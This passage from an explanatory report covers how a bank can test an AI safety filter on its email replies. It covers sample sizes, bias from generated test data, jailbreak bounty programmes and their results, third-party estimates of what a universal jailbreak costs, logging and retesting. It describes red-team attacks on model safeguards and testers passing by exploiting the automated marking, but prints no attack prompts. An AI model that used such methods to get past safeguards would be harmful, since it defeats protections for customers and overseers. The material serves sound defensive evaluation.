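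Suppose the first model writes 50 bad replies to 1,000 difficult emails, and the filter stops 38 of them. Its measured recall is 76%, but with only 50 bad replies, the true figure could be from about 63% to 86%. To narrow the margin to about five percentage points either way, the bank would need about 300 bad replies, and therefore about 6,000 difficult emails.

Writing so many emails by hand would take months, so the bank will probably use a model to generate some of them, along with examples of bad replies. Generated samples can distort the results. In the first run of BELLS-O, Ministral detected about 97% of the harmful samples and won by a wide margin, but many of those samples came from an uncensored model made by the same developer, Mistral. After another model paraphrased them, Ministral's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other filter's score changed much. Waibl and colleagues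 concluded that Ministral had detected traces of the related model's writing. The bank should generate its test replies with a model unrelated to the filter, and compare the results with those for replies that staff wrote or found.

Another useful test changes the email but keeps the reply the same. Lek and colleagues checked whether the prompt improperly influenced filters meant to judge the response. WildGuard changed its decision in about 30% of cases, and LLaDA-Guard in 6%. At the bank, some changes in the verdict are correct, but a polite or angry tone in the email shouldn't affect it.

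The bank also has to test the software around the models, both with the gate tests described earlier and with realistic traffic. It can replay its busiest hour at double speed to see whether verdicts arrive in time and how many timeouts go to staff. Cunningham and colleagues treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement, because faults like the 128-token flaw can work as jailbreaks.

### Testers who adapt

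An organisation needs people to try repeatedly to get past the filter, because a fixed set of test emails can't show what happens when a fraudster learns from each failure. Anthropic's 2025 programme is a useful example because Sharma and colleagues describe its rules in some detail.

The company ran it through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced testers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Each had to find a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The testers knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could submit a report, learn which of their answers had passed, and try once more.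 A report could earn up to $15,000, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

An answer passed if it contained at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. Another model marked the answers against lists of expected points. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best tester passed on six across all their reports combined. Only four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so a test with two or three questions could have given a very different result.

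Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" is conservative. The company estimated the effort from usage logs and a survey of testers, which gave an average of 4,720 hours and a range of 3,242 to 7,417.

The result is less impressive because it came from the prototype filters, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later filters, with the 0.38% refusal rate, were tested only with automated attacks. No 2025 system combined thousands of hours of human testing with a low refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues also found that the most successful testers had mostly exploited the marking rather than the filters. A bank that uses a model to mark its tests should have staff read the answers that pass.

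Anthropic's goal differs from the bank's because making a weapon takes many steps, so a method that gets some questions answered may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the process has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten detailed answers only 0.6% of the time. The fraudster needs just one reply containing his telephone number, so the bank should count every success, not only methods that work repeatedly.

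In the 2026 tests, Anthropic offered testers up to $35,000. It also gave them sample questions with the marking scheme, which improved their reports but makes the later systems hard to compare with the earlier ones. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system. They found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak.

If discoveries occur at random, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 580 hours even though testers found nothing in 1,736 hours. That is less than four months of full-time work for one person. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the cascade of two external classifiers, with considerable effort and automated tools, after testers in the programme had found none. The bounty may not have attracted the most skilled attackers.

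### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic designed, ran and scored all these tests itself. Outside companies have tested Astra and Fable 5.1, but the developers themselves published many of the results. Independent evaluations are more useful for comparing developers, though they usually measure all of a model's safeguards together, so they can't isolate the filter's effect.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, published the broadest of these in July, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

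| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found below $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found below $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

FAR.AI calls these figures optimistic because they assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's own tools. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks. Even so, the method can't explain a difference of more than a hundredfold between leading models.

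The UK's AI Security Institute has experts test models' safeguards. Its testers recently got past those on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Computer Weekly reports that the institute has found a way past every system it has tested, but that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak has risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart; the second took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

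These gains don't cover everything a model can do. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that breaking one model took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes the improvement to developers' effort, including separate classifiers, and not to more capable models. The bank can therefore infer almost nothing about leaked balances from a strong result on weapons.

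The bank can still use FAR.AI's idea of putting a price on an attack. It can hire testers who know how the system works, give them test accounts, and pay them whenever a false telephone number reaches a test customer. If each success takes them 20 hours at $100 an hour, an attack costs about $2,000. The defence is poor if each success brings a fraudster $5,000, or if he can reuse the method on a thousand customers. After fixing a weakness, the bank can pay the testers to continue and see whether the price is rising.

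### What to log

After release, the bank needs enough information to explain any verdict and to notice when the filter changes. For each reply, ordinary code should record:

- the time, a reference to the reply, and its fingerprint
- the versions of both models, the policy and the threshold
- the score, the verdict and what the gate did
- how long the check took, including any retry or timeout
- the staff's decision, if the reply went to them

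The score is worth keeping along with the verdict, because it lets the bank calculate what another threshold would have done last month.

Daily totals, such as the number of blocked replies, are easy to watch. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks about 595 replies a day, and chance alone would rarely change this by more than 50. A day with 700 blocks could mean an attack, a new product that confuses the filter, or a change in the first model. A day with 300 is just as worrying, since the filter may have stopped recognising some replies it should block.

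Bad replies that the filter misses are harder to count, because nobody sees them unless a customer complains. In the example, five bad replies a day pass the filter among more than 99,000 good ones. If staff read 100 passed replies a day at random, they would find a bad one about every 200 days. Three of the five score between 0.3 and 0.5, a range that contains only about 1,500 replies a day. If staff read 100 of those a day instead, they would find a bad one about every five days. They should still read some replies with low scores, because a filter can be wrong with high confidence. Lek and colleagues found that several of the most accurate guard models made many of their mistakes with more than 90% confidence.

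### When to retest

The bank should repeat the fixed tests whenever it changes either model, the policy, the threshold, the first model's instructions or the records the filter receives. It will also need new test emails for a new language or kind of request. If a supplier can change a remote filter without notice, the nightly test replies suggested earlier will show when this happens.

Newer models need testing as carefully as any others. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of general models as jailbreak detectors, with both models in each pair from the same family. The newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms in five of the pairs, but in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks. For example, GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% of the harmless requests and 86.4% of the attacks, while GPT-5.2 flagged 15.9% and 90.5%. A bank that monitored only complaints about blocked replies would not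 have noticed that the upgrade caught fewer attacks.

The safest way to introduce a new filter is to run it in shadow for a few weeks while the old one still decides which replies to release. Staff then need to read only the replies where the two disagree. If the new filter would have released something that the old one rightly blocked, the bank can adjust the threshold or add training examples before any customer is affected.

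Tests with human attackers are too expensive to repeat after every change, but Cunningham and colleagues consider it essential to run them regularly, because developers who rely on synthetic tests can end up with a filter that does well only on those tests. For one comparison, they used only attacks from people whose attempts had never been used in training. The bank can do the same by keeping some of its testers' attacks out of training. It should bring the testers back at least once a year, and sooner if a successful fraud or a newly published attack suggests that the old results no longer hold.
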